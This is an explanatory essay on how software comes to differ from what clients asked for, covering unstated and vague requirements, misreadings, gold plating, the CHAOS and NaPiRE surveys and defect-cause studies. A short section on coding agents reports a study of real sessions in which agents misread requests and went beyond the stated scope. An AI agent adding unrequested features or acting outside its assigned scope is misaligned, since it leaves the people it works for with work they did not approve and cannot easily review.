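# Misunderstood requirements and gold plating in software projects, and what they teach about supervising AI agents

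## How software comes to differ from what was asked

Developers mostly write software for other people. A client describes a problem, and the developers write a program to solve it. Often the program runs well but leaves the problem unsolved, because it does something other than what the client wanted. The client may have forgotten to mention a need, or the developers may have taken a word in another sense. They may also have built features that no requirement calls for, a habit known as gold plating. Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that tries to prevent these mismatches by finding out what a client needs, writing it down, checking it and keeping it up to date. The field grew up around human developers, but it now also has to deal with coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands by themselves to carry out software tasks.

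A requirement is something the client needs the software to do, or a limit it must respect, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Glinz, van Loenhoud and colleagues (2022) insist on this last point in *Foundation Level Handbook*, a training text for requirements engineers. A specification is the written statement of the requirements from which developers or agents build. Professionals use "requirement" more loosely. Glinz (2025), in *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology*, gives it three meanings: a need that someone with a stake in the system perceives, a capability or property that the system shall have, and the written record of either. Using one word for both the need and the record hides the differences between them, and much of the trouble starts with those differences.

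### From a need to a delivered product

Suppose a shop owner is tired of angry phone calls about parcels that have not arrived. When he turns this need into a request, he leaves out whatever seems too obvious to mention and adds a solution of his own. Easterbrook (2004) observes in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, that people tend to answer questions about their needs with ideas for solutions. So the owner asks for reminder emails and never mentions the phone calls.

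Next, someone turns the request into a specification and has to pick one exact meaning for each loose word. The programmer turns the specification into code, and may overlook a line, make an ordinary mistake or add something nobody requested. By the time the shop starts to use the product, its business may have changed. Easterbrook adds that delivery changes the problem too, because a user who sees an early version will usually think of new things she would like it to do.

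Copying the need straight into the specification would not solve most of these problems. The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out why in the 1990s. Their explanation, which Easterbrook follows, starts from the fact that a requirement concerns the world, while a program has access to only a small part of it.

The requirement for a locked building might be that only authorised people get in. A computer at the door can't detect authority, but it can register a typed password, so the specification is to unlock the door when someone enters a valid password. Assumptions about the world, which Easterbrook calls domain properties, connect the specification to the requirement. In this case, they are that authorised people receive passwords, remember them and keep them secret. A specification S is adequate when S and the domain properties D together imply the requirements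 R. If the same lock is installed in a care home where residents share passwords because they can never remember them, D is false, and unauthorised people get in even though the program meets S in every detail.

Many authors do not distinguish requirements from specifications. Easterbrook mentions a well-known textbook and a standard from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, that treat the requirements as whatever the specification contains. By that definition, a need that nobody wrote down is not a requirement, and a developer who missed it did nothing wrong, though few clients would agree.

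### One request, five faults

The owner's full request is "Send customers a reminder when their order is late." This is an ordinary thing to ask for, but it can go wrong in five ways that people often lump together as "misunderstood requirements".

Some customers have opted out of mail from the shop, but the owner's request leaves them out. The owner has not written to these people for years and assumes that nobody will. This is an unstated requirement, a need that the client assumed and never expressed. The request contains no unclear wording about these customers that would prompt the developer to ask. Glinz and colleagues recommend watching people at work because some habits are so familiar that nobody thinks to describe them. They also point to a worse variant, in which two people understand each other perfectly and still miss a need because neither considered it. Quite possibly neither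 the owner nor the developer has ever thought about whether an opt-out from advertising should also stop a message about the customer's own parcel.

The owner did state the requirement about "late" orders, but too vaguely. The sentence could refer to orders the shop has not shipped or orders the carrier has not delivered. It lacks what Glinz calls unambiguity, the degree to which different people cannot understand a requirement differently. The developer chooses "unshipped", which is reasonable because the shop's database records when a parcel leaves, while only the carrier knows when it arrives.

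Suppose instead that the owner had written, "Late means the parcel has not reached the customer by the delivery date shown at checkout." But the developer's last client used "delivery date" for the day the warehouse handed a parcel to the carrier, and she automatically reads it the same way here. She has misread a clear statement. A misreading is a sincere but wrong interpretation that neither side notices at the time because both believe they agree. Glinz and colleagues call this false shared understanding. The program comes out much the same as it did with the vague wording, but better wording would not have helped, because the sentence was already clear.

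A requirement can also change after everyone has understood it. Three weeks into the work, the carrier starts sending its own delay notices, and the owner now wants reminders only for orders still in his warehouse. If nobody tells the developer, she delivers exactly what he asked for in week one. Glinz and colleagues treat such changes as normal and list causes such as new business processes, competitors' products and clients who change their minds. They admit that this gives requirements engineers two conflicting goals, because a team has to let requirements change but cannot work if they change every day.

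The developer may also add features nobody requested. She thinks customers would like text messages as well, and that the owner would enjoy a dashboard with a chart of late orders, so she builds both. This is called gold plating, and it usually comes from goodwill or interest in the technology. But the text messages need phone numbers, a paid service and their own opt-out list, and the dashboard needs a login because it displays customer data. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) warns that "free" features are rarely free, partly because each one adds more to test and gives attackers more to target.

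Surveys separate the faults in a similar way. In *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016) asked practitioners to rank problems and name the ones that cause projects to fail. Their list has separate entries for hidden requirements, underspecified requirements, moving targets and gold plating, but none for a clear request that the developer misread. The nearest is "communication flaws" between the team and the customer, which could cover nearly anything. Real cases also mix the faults. A vague sentence makes a misreading more likely, and it may be impossible to settle whether a request was underspecified or misread.

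### Why the tests pass

The developer is careful, so she writes automated tests for her reminder program. She has taken "late" to mean unshipped.

- An order is still in the warehouse the day after its promised shipping date. The program should send one email.
- An order shipped on time. The program should send nothing, however long the parcel takes to arrive.
- A customer has already had a reminder for this order. The program should not send another.

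All three tests pass. Then a parcel leaves on time but sits in a depot for two weeks. The customer calls, angry, and the owner wants to know why no reminder went out. The program did what the second test requires. That test is worse than no test, because a program that did what the owner meant would fail it. No test covers customers who opted out, because the developer did not know there was anything to test.

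Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks the product against the specification, from validation, which checks it against what the client needs. The developer verified her program against her own reading of the request, but nobody validated it.

Easterbrook divides the two into four checks, and an aircraft example from Jackson shows why all four matter. Reverse thrust slows a plane after landing, and the requirement is that it should work only while the plane is moving on the runway. The software cannot sense this, but it can receive pulses from a sensor on the wheels. So the specification enables reverse thrust if and only if there are pulses. Two domain properties link the specification to the requirement: the sensor sends pulses if and only if the wheels are turning, and the wheels are turning if and only if the plane is moving on the runway.

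The first check is whether the program satisfies the specification, which engineers can largely automate. The second is whether the specification, given the domain properties, satisfies the requirement, and here it does. Easterbrook counts both of these as verification. Validation consists of the other two checks, whether the engineers found all the relevant requirements and whether they got the relevant domain properties right. Here they got the domain properties wrong, because a plane that touches down lightly on a wet runway can move along it while its wheels stay still. Easterbrook also jokes that mice might stow away in the wheel compartments and use the wheels for exercise. Nobody can list every way in which the world might break an assumption, so validation always involves judgement, and two competent people may disagree about the result.

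An acceptance test is a concrete check, agreed with the client, that decides whether a requirement is met. For the shop it might read: "An order promised for Friday has not reached the customer by Saturday morning, so the customer gets one email." The owner can say whether that is what he had in mind without reading code. If he and the developer go through a few such cases before she starts, they will probably notice the problem with "late". He will mention the opt-outs only if one of the cases happens to remind him of them.

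Acceptance tests would not reveal the dashboard, even if the owner and the developer had found every requirement and written a test for each. A product that sends the right emails to the right people would pass them all, with or without text messages and a chart of late orders. Tests derived from requirements check for what should be there, so they catch an extra only if it breaks a required feature or a stated limit, such as "contact customers by email only". To find the other extras, someone has to start from the code and look for the requirement behind each part. This is possible with traceability, which means recording links from each requirement to the code that implements it, and back. The dashboard code would not be linked to any requirement.

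### Gold plating and its neighbours

Whether an extra counts as gold plating depends largely on who wanted it. If the owner calls in week four to ask for text messages and the developer agrees, that is scope creep, the growth of a project's agreed content after the start, usually at the client's request. The code may be identical to what the developer would have written if he had added the feature unasked. PMTips' *Scope Creep Be Very Afraid*, an article for project managers, makes the same distinction and attributes gold plating to the supplier.

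A request can also be excessive from the start. In Coding Horror's *Gold Plating*, the programmer Jeff Atwood quotes two entries from a list of classic mistakes in Steve McConnell's book *Rapid Development*. One is developer gold-plating, the kind described so far. The other is requirements gold-plating, where a project has more requirements than it needs before coding begins. Researchers also use a wider term, over-requirement, which means specifying more than the client or the market needs and includes gold plating. If the owner had insisted that every reminder go out within one second of the deadline, the developer would have been following instructions, and the owner would have been responsible for the waste. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* attributes one project's failure partly to a demand for 99.99999% reliability, which allows about three seconds of downtime a year.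 *The Illusion of Requirements in Software Development* (2013) argues that the word "requirement" denotes something compulsory, that many projects may have few if any real requirements, and that calling optional features requirements confuses developers and discourages innovation.

Some work that nobody requested is necessary. The reminder program has to record who has already been emailed, or customers will get the same message every night. The owner did not ask for that record and will never see it, but the reminders he asked for depend on it. Glinz's glossary allows for work items whose only purpose is to enable required features.

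Refactoring, which means improving the internal structure of code without changing its observable behaviour, is harder to classify. Atwood concedes that all refactoring is gold plating in the purest sense, since users see no benefit, but defends it because code that nobody tidies becomes impossible to maintain. One rough test is whether removing an item would cause any requirement to fail, now or at the next change. Removing the record of sent emails would, but removing the dashboard would not. For refactoring, the answer depends on a guess about future changes, so developers will keep disagreeing about it.

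Developers can still take initiative by suggesting an idea before they build it. Glinz and colleagues describe an insurance company whose agents wanted zoom buttons for a report with 18 columns, far too wide for their laptops. A good requirements engineer first asks some questions and learns that tablets will soon replace the laptops and that the company can drop three of the columns. The engineer then suggests a report that opens with the six important columns at full width and the others collapsed. This goes well beyond the request, but the stakeholders can turn it down before anyone has built it. The developer could likewise have suggested the text messages to the owner in one line of an email.

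### The same faults with an AI builder

A coding agent often starts from a request as short as the shop owner's. Where the request leaves something open, the agent must either ask or act on a plausible reading. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the same faults in logs of real sessions. They give the example of an agent that took "pagination" to mean infinite scroll when the developer wanted separate pages, and they also record agents going beyond the stated scope. An agent that writes its own tests can carry one misreading into both the code and the tests, just as the shop's developer did.

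## What practitioners and experts say makes projects fail

Writers often name misunderstood requirements as a leading cause of project failure, or even the leading cause. Most of the evidence comes from asking developers and managers what went wrong. These surveys cover thousands of projects, but the answers depend heavily on whom the researchers ask, which causes they list and what they count as a failure.

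### The CHAOS report

The most famous of these surveys is *CHAOS* (1995) by the Standish Group, an American research firm. It is usually called the 1994 CHAOS report, after the year Standish collected the data. The respondents were 365 IT executives at companies and public bodies, whose answers covered 8,380 applications.

Standish classed 16.2% of the projects as successful because they finished on time and on budget with every feature in the initial specification. Another 52.7% were "challenged", meaning that they finished late, over budget and with fewer features than planned. Companies cancelled the remaining 31.1%.

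This definition of success covers verification but not validation. Standish would have counted the reminder program as a success if the shop's developer had delivered it on schedule, even if customers were still calling about their parcels. The project would no longer have qualified if the owner had sensibly dropped a feature in week three.

Standish also asked the executives for their opinions about causes. For cancelled projects, their most frequent answers were incomplete requirements (13.1% of responses), lack of user involvement (12.4%) and lack of resources (10.6%). Changing requirements came sixth (8.7%). For challenged projects, the most frequent answers were lack of user input (12.8%), incomplete requirements (12.3%) and changing requirements (11.8%).

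Incomplete requirements were the most common answer for cancelled projects, but made up only about one answer in eight. Together with lack of user involvement and changing requirements, they accounted for 34% of answers for cancelled projects and 37% for challenged ones. That makes requirements the largest group of complaints, though most answers named something else. Neither top ten includes misreading a clear request. Gold plating is missing too, and Standish praised a Hyatt hotel reservation system for arriving early, under budget and "with extra features".

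Standish compared individual successes and failures only in four case studies. The successes were the Hyatt system and a project at Banco Itamarati, a Brazilian bank. The failures were a driver-licence system in California and CONFIRM, a $165 million reservation system for hotels and car rental. Standish marked each case against ten success factors. Both successes had user involvement, proper planning, small milestones and three other factors that both failures lacked. A clear statement of requirements was not one of these six factors, because the bank's project succeeded without one. The four cases are weak evidence, because they were hand-picked and marked by people who already knew how each had ended, but they give little support to the idea that clear requirements are important.

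### Doubts about the CHAOS figures

Much of the Standish report's fame comes from its average cost overrun of 189%. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken (2006) compared this figure with three earlier North American surveys, which found averages of 33% or 34%. Standish's average left out successful projects, which the other surveys included, but Standish's data had too few successes for that to explain the gap.

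Part of the problem may be that Standish confused the overrun with the total cost. In some places it wrote that projects overran by 189%, and in others that they cost 189% of the estimate, which would be an overrun of 89%. When Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from Standish's own table, they got close to 89%, which is still far above the other surveys. They also found it hard to believe that the industry had improved as fast as Standish's later figures implied, with the average overrun dropping from 142% in 1996 to 69% in 1998.

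Jørgensen and Moløkken asked Standish how it had selected its projects. Standish replied that providing this information would be like giving away its business. In a later edition of the report, the researchers found a description of the original mailing, in which Standish had contacted a random sample of top IT executives, "asking them to share failure stories". If Standish got its data this way, a high failure rate is to be expected.

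Jim Johnson, who founded Standish, gave Hartmann a different account in *Jim Johnson of the Standish Group* (2006). He said that Standish does not ask for failed projects, and that the first study was a mass mailing, "perhaps somewhat random because of the low response level". But a low response rate usually makes a sample less random, since people with a story to tell are more likely to reply. Johnson also said that the methodology had always been public, which is hard to reconcile with the answer the researchers had received. According to InfoQ, Standish had its own concerns and left its 1996 survey unpublished while it investigated why failures had gone up and overruns had gone down.

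In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, Eveleens and Verhoef (2010) applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects, and the results bore no resemblance to how those projects had gone. A project's score depends on its first estimate, so a manager can produce a "success" by padding the budget. Eveleens and Verhoef argue that managing by such definitions corrupts estimation, and that an average over organisations with different, unknown biases is meaningless. Johnson knew about the padding, which he called sandbagging, and told Hartmann that Standish had to watch for it.

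Average overruns can also differ between surveys by chance. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overrun*, studied 5,392 IT projects and concluded that overruns follow a power law, in which a few projects overrun enormously. A survey's average therefore depends heavily on whether its sample includes one of them.

None of these critics examined the ranked causes. A sample full of failure stories is less of a problem for the ranking, because a study of why projects fail needs failures. But executives asked for a story will probably pick a memorable one, and memorable failures may have unusual causes. Standish also doesn't explain whether the executives chose causes from a list or wrote their own. The ranking is best read as a record of what a few hundred IT executives blamed for failures in 1994.

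### NaPiRE: which requirements problems hurt most

Méndez Fernández and colleagues were much more open about their method in the NaPiRE (Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering) survey series. In the 2014/15 round, they invited one representative from each company, or from each business unit of a large one. Of the 354 who agreed to take part, 228 in ten countries finished the questionnaire, about a third of them in Brazil. Each respondent picked the five most critical problems from a list of 21, then marked any of those five that had been a major cause of project failure.

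| Problem | Companies citing it | Of these, blamed it for failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 | 43 | 39% |
| Communication flaws between team and customer | 93 | 45 | 48% |
| Moving targets | 76 | 39 | 51% |
| Underspecified requirements | 76 | 28 | 37% |
| Not enough time | 72 | 24 | 33% |
| Communication flaws within the team | 62 | 25 | 40% |
| Difficulty separating requirements from known solutions | 56 | 10 | 18% |
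| Insufficient support by the customer | 45 | 24 | 53% |
| Inconsistent requirements | 44 | 15 | 34% |
| Weak access to customer needs | 42 | 16 | 38% |

Nearly half of all companies cited incomplete or hidden requirements, putting them well ahead of every other problem in the first column. In the last column they rank fifth, behind insufficient customer support, moving targets and both kinds of communication flaw. The order changes because the first column mostly reflects how common a problem is, while the last reflects how often it made projects fail among the companies that had it.

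One plausible explanation is that a team can repair a gap in the requirements once somebody notices it, though the repair takes time. The effects that companies reported fit this explanation. For incomplete requirements, they most often named time overruns, rework after implementation and poor quality, each in about a tenth of the answers. For moving targets, time overruns made up 27% of the answers and budget overruns 13%. A team whose customer is absent or hard to talk to has lost its best way to find the gaps, and the three problems with the highest failure shares all concern dealings with the customer. Méndez Fernández and colleagues quote one respondent as saying, "Customer is busy and skips meetings."

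But the shares rest on small numbers, and gaps of around ten points could easily be chance. The exception is the 18% for customers who have trouble separating what they need from a solution they already know, which is well below the share for incomplete requirements. The shop owner has this trouble when he asks for reminder emails but wants fewer phone calls. A quarter of the companies put it among their five worst problems, yet few of them blamed a failure on it. Perhaps developers usually work out the real need, or perhaps they deliver the emails, close the project as a success and never learn that the owner still gets too many calls.

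Gold plating missed the top ten in 2014/15, after ranking tenth in the first round, when 58 German companies answered. It appeared in the 2014/15 results only when the researchers divided the companies by size and working method. Two of the four medium-sized companies that worked to a fixed plan had chosen it, but Méndez Fernández and colleagues warn against reading much into so small a group. Respondents could blame a failure only on a problem they had already put in their top five, so these results can't show how often gold plating contributed to failures without being a top-five problem. Developers may also be slow to name their own extra features as a critical problem.

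A bigger limitation is that nearly every entry on the list of 21 problems concerns requirements or the people who supply them, because that was the subject of the survey. A company that had lost a project to an unrealistic estimate or an unreliable database had nowhere to report it. NaPiRE can therefore rank requirements problems against each other, but not against other causes of project failure. The researchers wanted more open questions in the next round, planned for 2017, because they felt that the ready-made list had led respondents to give overly simple answers.

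### When requirements compete with other causes

Experts who rank all kinds of project risk place requirements problems high, though not usually first. Boehm (1991), in *Software Risk Management*, listed the top ten risks from a survey of experienced project managers. Staff shortfalls came first, followed by unrealistic schedules and budgets. The next four were building the wrong functions, building the wrong user interface, gold plating and a continuing stream of requirements changes.

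For *Identifying Software Project Risks* (2001), Schmidt, Lyytinen, Keil and Cule asked panels of experienced project managers in Finland, Hong Kong and the United States to propose risks, narrow down the list and rank what remained. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. Among the risks that all three panels selected, lack of commitment from top management ranked first, failure to gain commitment from users second and misunderstanding the requirements third.

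That third-place ranking is probably the best expert support for the literal claim, because the item refers to misunderstood requirements, not just incomplete or changing ones. But the panels ranked risks by how dangerous they considered them, not by counting what had gone wrong. The panelists were also project managers, and their top two risks were other people's lack of commitment.

Steve McConnell got a different result when his company, Construx, surveyed practitioners about classic software mistakes. He writes in *Why Requirements Weren't More Prominent in Construx's Classic Mistakes Survey* that respondents could choose from five requirements-related mistakes, including feature creep, lack of user involvement and requirements gold plating. Only feature creep made the overall top ten, at number seven, and none of the five made the top ten for severity. A reader from the aerospace and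 defence industry wondered why requirements had ranked so low.

McConnell wasn't very surprised, because some other surveys had left out the mistakes that ranked above poor requirements in his, so their respondents could not have ranked those mistakes higher. Some had asked only project managers or looked only at business systems. He also thought poor requirements were often a symptom of other problems. A team with an overly optimistic schedule cuts its requirements work short, and a team that skimps on quality checks discovers the consequences late.

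His first argument can also be used against him because, as he admitted, the Construx list had no entry for bad requirements as such. A respondent with a badly specified project had to choose between narrower labels like "unclear project vision", and splitting one complaint over several labels can push all of them down a ranking. His point about symptoms has support elsewhere. When Méndez Fernández and colleagues asked companies what caused their requirements problems, the most common answers were lack of time and inexperienced staff, each named by 18%.

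For *Why Did Your Project Fail?* (2009), Cerpa and Verner analysed 70 projects in the United States, Australia and Chile that practitioners considered failures. Most had fewer than ten developers. In 73% of the projects, somebody had set the delivery date without adequate requirements information, and 81% had bad estimates. These problems are hard to separate, because nobody can estimate the work for an undefined product. In 24 projects the project manager had no say in the estimates, and in about 88% of those the delivery decision was also based on inadequate requirements.

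Cerpa and Verner describe a likely chain of events. The customer spends too little time with the developers, so the requirements are poor, the estimate comes out too low, and the company adds staff too late to help. They concede that they can show that these factors are related, but not which caused which. For instance, inadequate staffing might cause poor requirements rather than result from them. Almost any of these factors could look like the cause of failure, and which one a respondent names may depend mostly on their role in the project.

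### The 70% figure

The reader who wrote to McConnell had another reason to be puzzled, having read that up to 70% of project failures come from incomplete and poorly communicated requirements. The figure appears in many places. *Beginning at the end* (Stieglitz, 2012), a conference paper, opens with "over 70 percent". Kerton's *Flawed Requirements Trigger 70% of Project Failures*, from the advisory firm Info-Tech, has the figure in its title.

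An earlier version appeared in the magazine CIO, where Lindquist's *Required* (2005) put the share at "as many as 71 percent" and attributed the figure to unnamed "analysts". In August 2003, ITWeb published *Lack of project management skills a major IT issue for many organisations*, an article by analysts at META Group, another advisory firm. They wrote that 60 to 70% of project failures "can be tied directly to poor requirements processes". The article cites surveys for some of its other numbers but gives no study, sample or method for this one.

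No earlier source has turned up, although META Group may well have taken the number from someone else. In November 2002 a third advisory firm, Giga, had published a similar but much weaker claim. In *Do the Math*, Visitacion (2002) wrote that more than 60% of American software projects fail and that poor requirements are "one of the top five reasons". Someone could easily have merged those two statements into the claim that requirements cause 60% of failures, but there is no proof that anyone did.

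A second 70% figure, for the share of software projects that fail, adds to the confusion. In *IT Failure Rates*, Glass (2005) guessed that most readers would give that number if asked, and suspected that many such "known" facts go back to very few sources. One way to reach a number that high is to add CHAOS's challenged projects to its cancelled ones. Johnson told Hartmann that this is misleading, because a project that runs a million dollars over budget may still be worth more than it cost.

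The figure keeps growing. Info-Tech Research Group now blames poor requirements for as much as 78% of failures and credits the number to a 2024 page by ZipDo. A better-documented estimate is lower. The Project Management Institute surveyed more than 2,000 project practitioners and business analysts, and its *Requirements Management* estimates that 47% of unsuccessful projects missed their goals because of poor requirements management. That estimate still rests on respondents' opinions, and "requirements management" is a broad label.

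### Who answers, and about which projects

The people who answered these surveys mostly built software or managed those who did. Hardly any were clients or users. It is natural for developers and managers to blame the clients or users, and "incomplete requirements" and "insufficient support by customer" are both answers that place the blame there. An analyst at a bank told Standish that the problem was "brain-dead users, just plain brain-dead users".

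People's roles also affect whether they call a project a failure. Cerpa and Verner learned that in some organisations no project manager could risk admitting to one. Managers repeatedly assured them that projects had succeeded even when those projects had delivered none of their benefits, while developers on the same projects were much more likely to call them failures.

The categories also overlap, which makes the blame even harder to interpret. In the case of the customers who had opted out of the shop's mail, the developer would say that the owner never mentioned them and tick "incomplete or hidden requirements", while the owner would say that the developer never asked and tick "communication flaws". In the NaPiRE data, communication flaws with the customer even appear both as a problem and as a cause of other problems. When one of these labels ranks a few points above another, the difference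 may only reflect which phrase came to mind more easily.

The most serious gap is the lack of successful projects to compare with. Cerpa and Verner had 235 usable questionnaires but set aside the 165 that did not describe failures. Of the failed projects, 73% set a delivery date without adequate requirements, but this does not show that doing so made failure more likely, because the other projects may have done it just as often. If 73% of those projects had also done it, projects with and without adequate requirements would have failed at the same rate. If 30% had, about half of the projects with inadequate requirements would have failed, compared with one in seven of the rest.

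A few researchers have compared these opinions with projects that went well. Méndez Fernández and colleagues mention a survey in Australia and the United States in which the best predictors of success were good requirements, customer involvement and effective requirements management. They also cite a German study in which success did not depend on the degree of management support. Yet the CHAOS executives had ranked executive support second among their success factors, and the Delphi panels had put its absence at the top of their risks. Experienced people can therefore agree on a cause that such a comparison does not support.

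The evidence on requirements has held up better in such checks, but it is correlational. Ellis and Berry (2011), in *Quantifying the Impact of Requirements Definition and Management Process Maturity*, found that organisations with more mature requirements practices were significantly more successful with their business applications. Companies that handle requirements well probably also hire good people and set realistic deadlines, which could account for part of the difference, as could Ellis's job at a consulting firm.

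## What defect records and accident investigations show

Survey respondents describe whole projects, often years later, and most have a reason to prefer one explanation over another. Someone writes a defect record when a particular fault turns up, usually before anyone knows how the project will end, so researchers can count faults instead of opinions. But the record only describes what the program did wrong, and someone still has to work out why.

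### Tracing a fault to its origin

In 1991 Nakajo and Kume traced the causes of about 700 errors in four commercial measuring and control products. Cramer (2022), in *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships*, describes the causal chain they used. Poor management leads to a flaw in the way people work, which leads to a human error, then a fault in the program and finally a system failure.

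In the shop, the failure is that a customer never got an email about a parcel stuck in a depot. The program fault is a condition that checks the shipping date. The human error is the developer's belief that "late" meant unshipped, and the flaw behind it is that nobody went through any example orders with the owner. Two studies can report different percentages because an analyst who stops at the program fault will file this as a coding error, while one who traces it to the developer's misunderstanding will file it as a requirements error.

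Companies that do this routinely call it defect causal analysis. Kalinowski, Curty and colleagues (2017) set out the usual six steps in *Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data*. A team picks a sample of defects, sorts them into classes and looks for systematic errors, which are mistakes that keep producing similar defects. It then decides on the main causes, proposes actions against them and documents the results. The classes for defects in a requirements document are omission, ambiguity, inconsistency, incorrect facts and extraneous information. Lauesen and Vinter analysed defect reports in a similar way to choose prevention practices to try.

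The method seems to work. Kalinowski and colleagues report that it helped IBM and two other large companies cut their defect rates by about half. At a company with around 25 employees, requirements defects fell by 46% and design defects by 50%, for an average effort of 15.5 hours. These are before-and-after figures, and a team may take more care when it knows someone is counting its defects. Still, such large drops would be surprising if the analysts usually picked the wrong causes.

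The weak point is tracing the human error to its cause, because the team has little to go on except its own memory. Kalinowski and colleagues built a network of probabilities that suggests likely causes for a given type of defect. If a team keeps leaving things out of its requirements, for example, the network suggests poorly qualified staff and customers who don't engage. These suggestions are based on 74 Brazilian companies' answers to the NaPiRE survey, so they are a decent start for a discussion, but using them also brings survey opinion back into the defect records.

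### What the classic studies counted

Albert Endres published one of the first large analyses of software errors in 1975. He studied DOS/VS, an operating system that IBM had developed in Germany and released in 1973. *Bugs, errors and causes from an 1975 paper* (Ghinda, 2023) reports that the records covered 740 problems, of which Endres classed 432 as program errors. Almost half of these errors had to do with understanding the problem, communicating it, or knowing the possible ways to solve it.

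The last item, which people who quote this result tend to forget, can include errors by programmers who understood a requirement but didn't know a suitable algorithm. Endres recommended better specification languages for this half of the errors, but also more training and easier access to algorithms. His "almost half" is therefore an upper limit on the share of errors caused by misunderstood requirements, and the true share could be much lower.

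Basili and Perricone (1984), in *Software Errors and Complexity*, examined a satellite planning program of about 90,000 lines, mostly Fortran. They attributed 48% of the errors to requirements or functional specifications that were "incorrect or misinterpreted". That category combines mistakes in the specifications with misreadings of them, so the figure doesn't show how many errors were misreadings. The requirements also kept growing and changing while the developers worked. A team that had already built several similar programs would probably have had a lower share of these errors.

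Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She focused on the 87 Voyager errors and 122 Galileo errors with potentially significant or catastrophic effects. Like Nakajo and Kume, she traced each one from the program fault to the human error and then to the process flaw.

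In about half of these safety-related faults (52% on Voyager, 47% on Galileo), the software did something other than what the requirements called for. In others, a limit had the wrong value or a necessary operation was missing, often a check on whether incoming data made sense. The main human error behind all of these was failing to recognise or understand the requirements. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of that sort involved a requirement that nobody had identified. Faults at the interfaces between components, by contrast, came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers, and rarely from poor communication within a team.

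Lutz also found that safety-related errors tended to come from inadequate requirements, while other errors more often came from design. This alone could make the share of errors attributed to requirements differ between studies, because a researcher who counts only serious errors will find a higher share than one who counts them all.

In *Requirements Engineering*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Luckhardt, Mendez and Schaffer give a lower figure. They attribute 33% of errors in software projects to insufficient requirements engineering, citing an analysis of fault records by Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova. But a fault in a requirement does not prove that too little requirements engineering was done, and coding faults are also among the most common types in those records. They also write that 36% of requirements errors lead to project failure. That figure comes from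 NaPiRE, where respondents were giving opinions about their worst problems, not counting errors.

The studies put the share of requirements problems anywhere from a third to a half, but each study counts different things. The kinds of requirements problem seem to vary less than their share. *Software Requirements: Are They Really a Problem?*, an early study, found the kinds surprisingly similar in two very different types of project.

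### Code that isn't there

Missing code keeps appearing in defect records and accident investigations. Glass, in *Persistent Software Errors*, studied errors that had survived until late in development and found that most were omitted logic, where the program was simpler than the problem. More than forty years later, NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) summarised 55 high-impact software incidents in aerospace and attributed 40% to absent code. Missing code is hard to find because reviewers read the code that exists and testers mostly test its functions.

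Code may be missing because a programmer skipped something the specification clearly required, rather than because the requirement was missing. Some requirements are also missing even though nobody misunderstood anything. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski studied seven spacecraft whose software requirements changed after launch because something had gone wrong in flight. To their surprise, the earlier requirements had rarely been incorrect. Most of the changes were new requirements to handle rare events or work around broken hardware. A defect analyst might well classify these as "missing requirements", along with needs the client forgot to mention, but a better conversation with the client could have revealed only the forgotten needs.

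### How much harm ambiguous wording does

Textbooks often warn about ambiguous requirements, and defect schemes usually have a class for them. *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, for example, sorts defects by the quality rule they break, and its classes include "ambiguous", "incorrect" and "incomplete". But a count of ambiguous sentences doesn't show whether a developer misread any of them, and the researchers who looked for actual damage from ambiguity found little.

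De Bruijn and Dekkers (2010), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, studied a project in which reviewers considered more than 90% of the requirements ambiguous. When De Bruijn and Dekkers traced the project's main issues to their causes, they found that only one issue came from an ambiguous requirement.

*Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected* (Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 industrial projects and found that those with more ambiguous requirements documents were not noticeably less successful. However, a project can contain many small misreadings and still count as a success, and 40 projects are too few to rule out a modest effect.

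Ribeiro and Berry (2020) studied the most worrying kind of ambiguity in *The Prevalence and Severity of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specifications*. An ambiguity is persistent if it survives normal reviews because each reader settles on one meaning and never notices the other. They judged that even persistent ambiguity did limited damage.

These results make sense if an ambiguous sentence causes harm only when two people read it differently and neither finds out. Most readers know enough about the business to pick the intended meaning, and those who are unsure can ask. The developer who took "late" to mean unshipped had only one sentence to work from and didn't ask. The ambiguity studies also fit rather well with Lutz's numbers, in which the most common problem, an unwritten requirement, was one that better wording can't fix.

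None of this rules out misreading as a cause of defects. A study that scores sentences for ambiguity would rate the owner's sentence about the delivery date as clear, but the developer still misread it.

### The price of finding out late

Much of the case for careful requirements work rests on the claim that late changes cost more than early ones. Luckhardt and colleagues reproduce figures from a 1999 article by Robert Grady, in which a requirements error that costs 1 unit to fix during requirements gathering costs 6.5 units during implementation, 15 in testing and 80 after deployment. In *A New Significant Categorization of Functional Requirements*, Berry, Lucena and colleagues say that adding a requirement to finished code costs at least ten times as much as including it from the start. The usual explanation, given by McConnell, is that changing one sentence in a specification can mean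 changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of the manual.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly all of the citations back to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. Boehm's curve combined data on large 1970s systems from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. It rises about a hundredfold before delivery. A second curve, for small projects, is much flatter, but people who copy the chart often leave it out.

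The original data points can no longer be checked, and for the TRW and GTE figures it isn't clear whether "cost" meant effort or money. Many later sources are worse. Menzies and colleagues examined a NASA table that listed nine "studies" of the effect and found that only Boehm's book drew on real project data. Four of the entries were fictitious examples, and the series that rises from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000 had no source.

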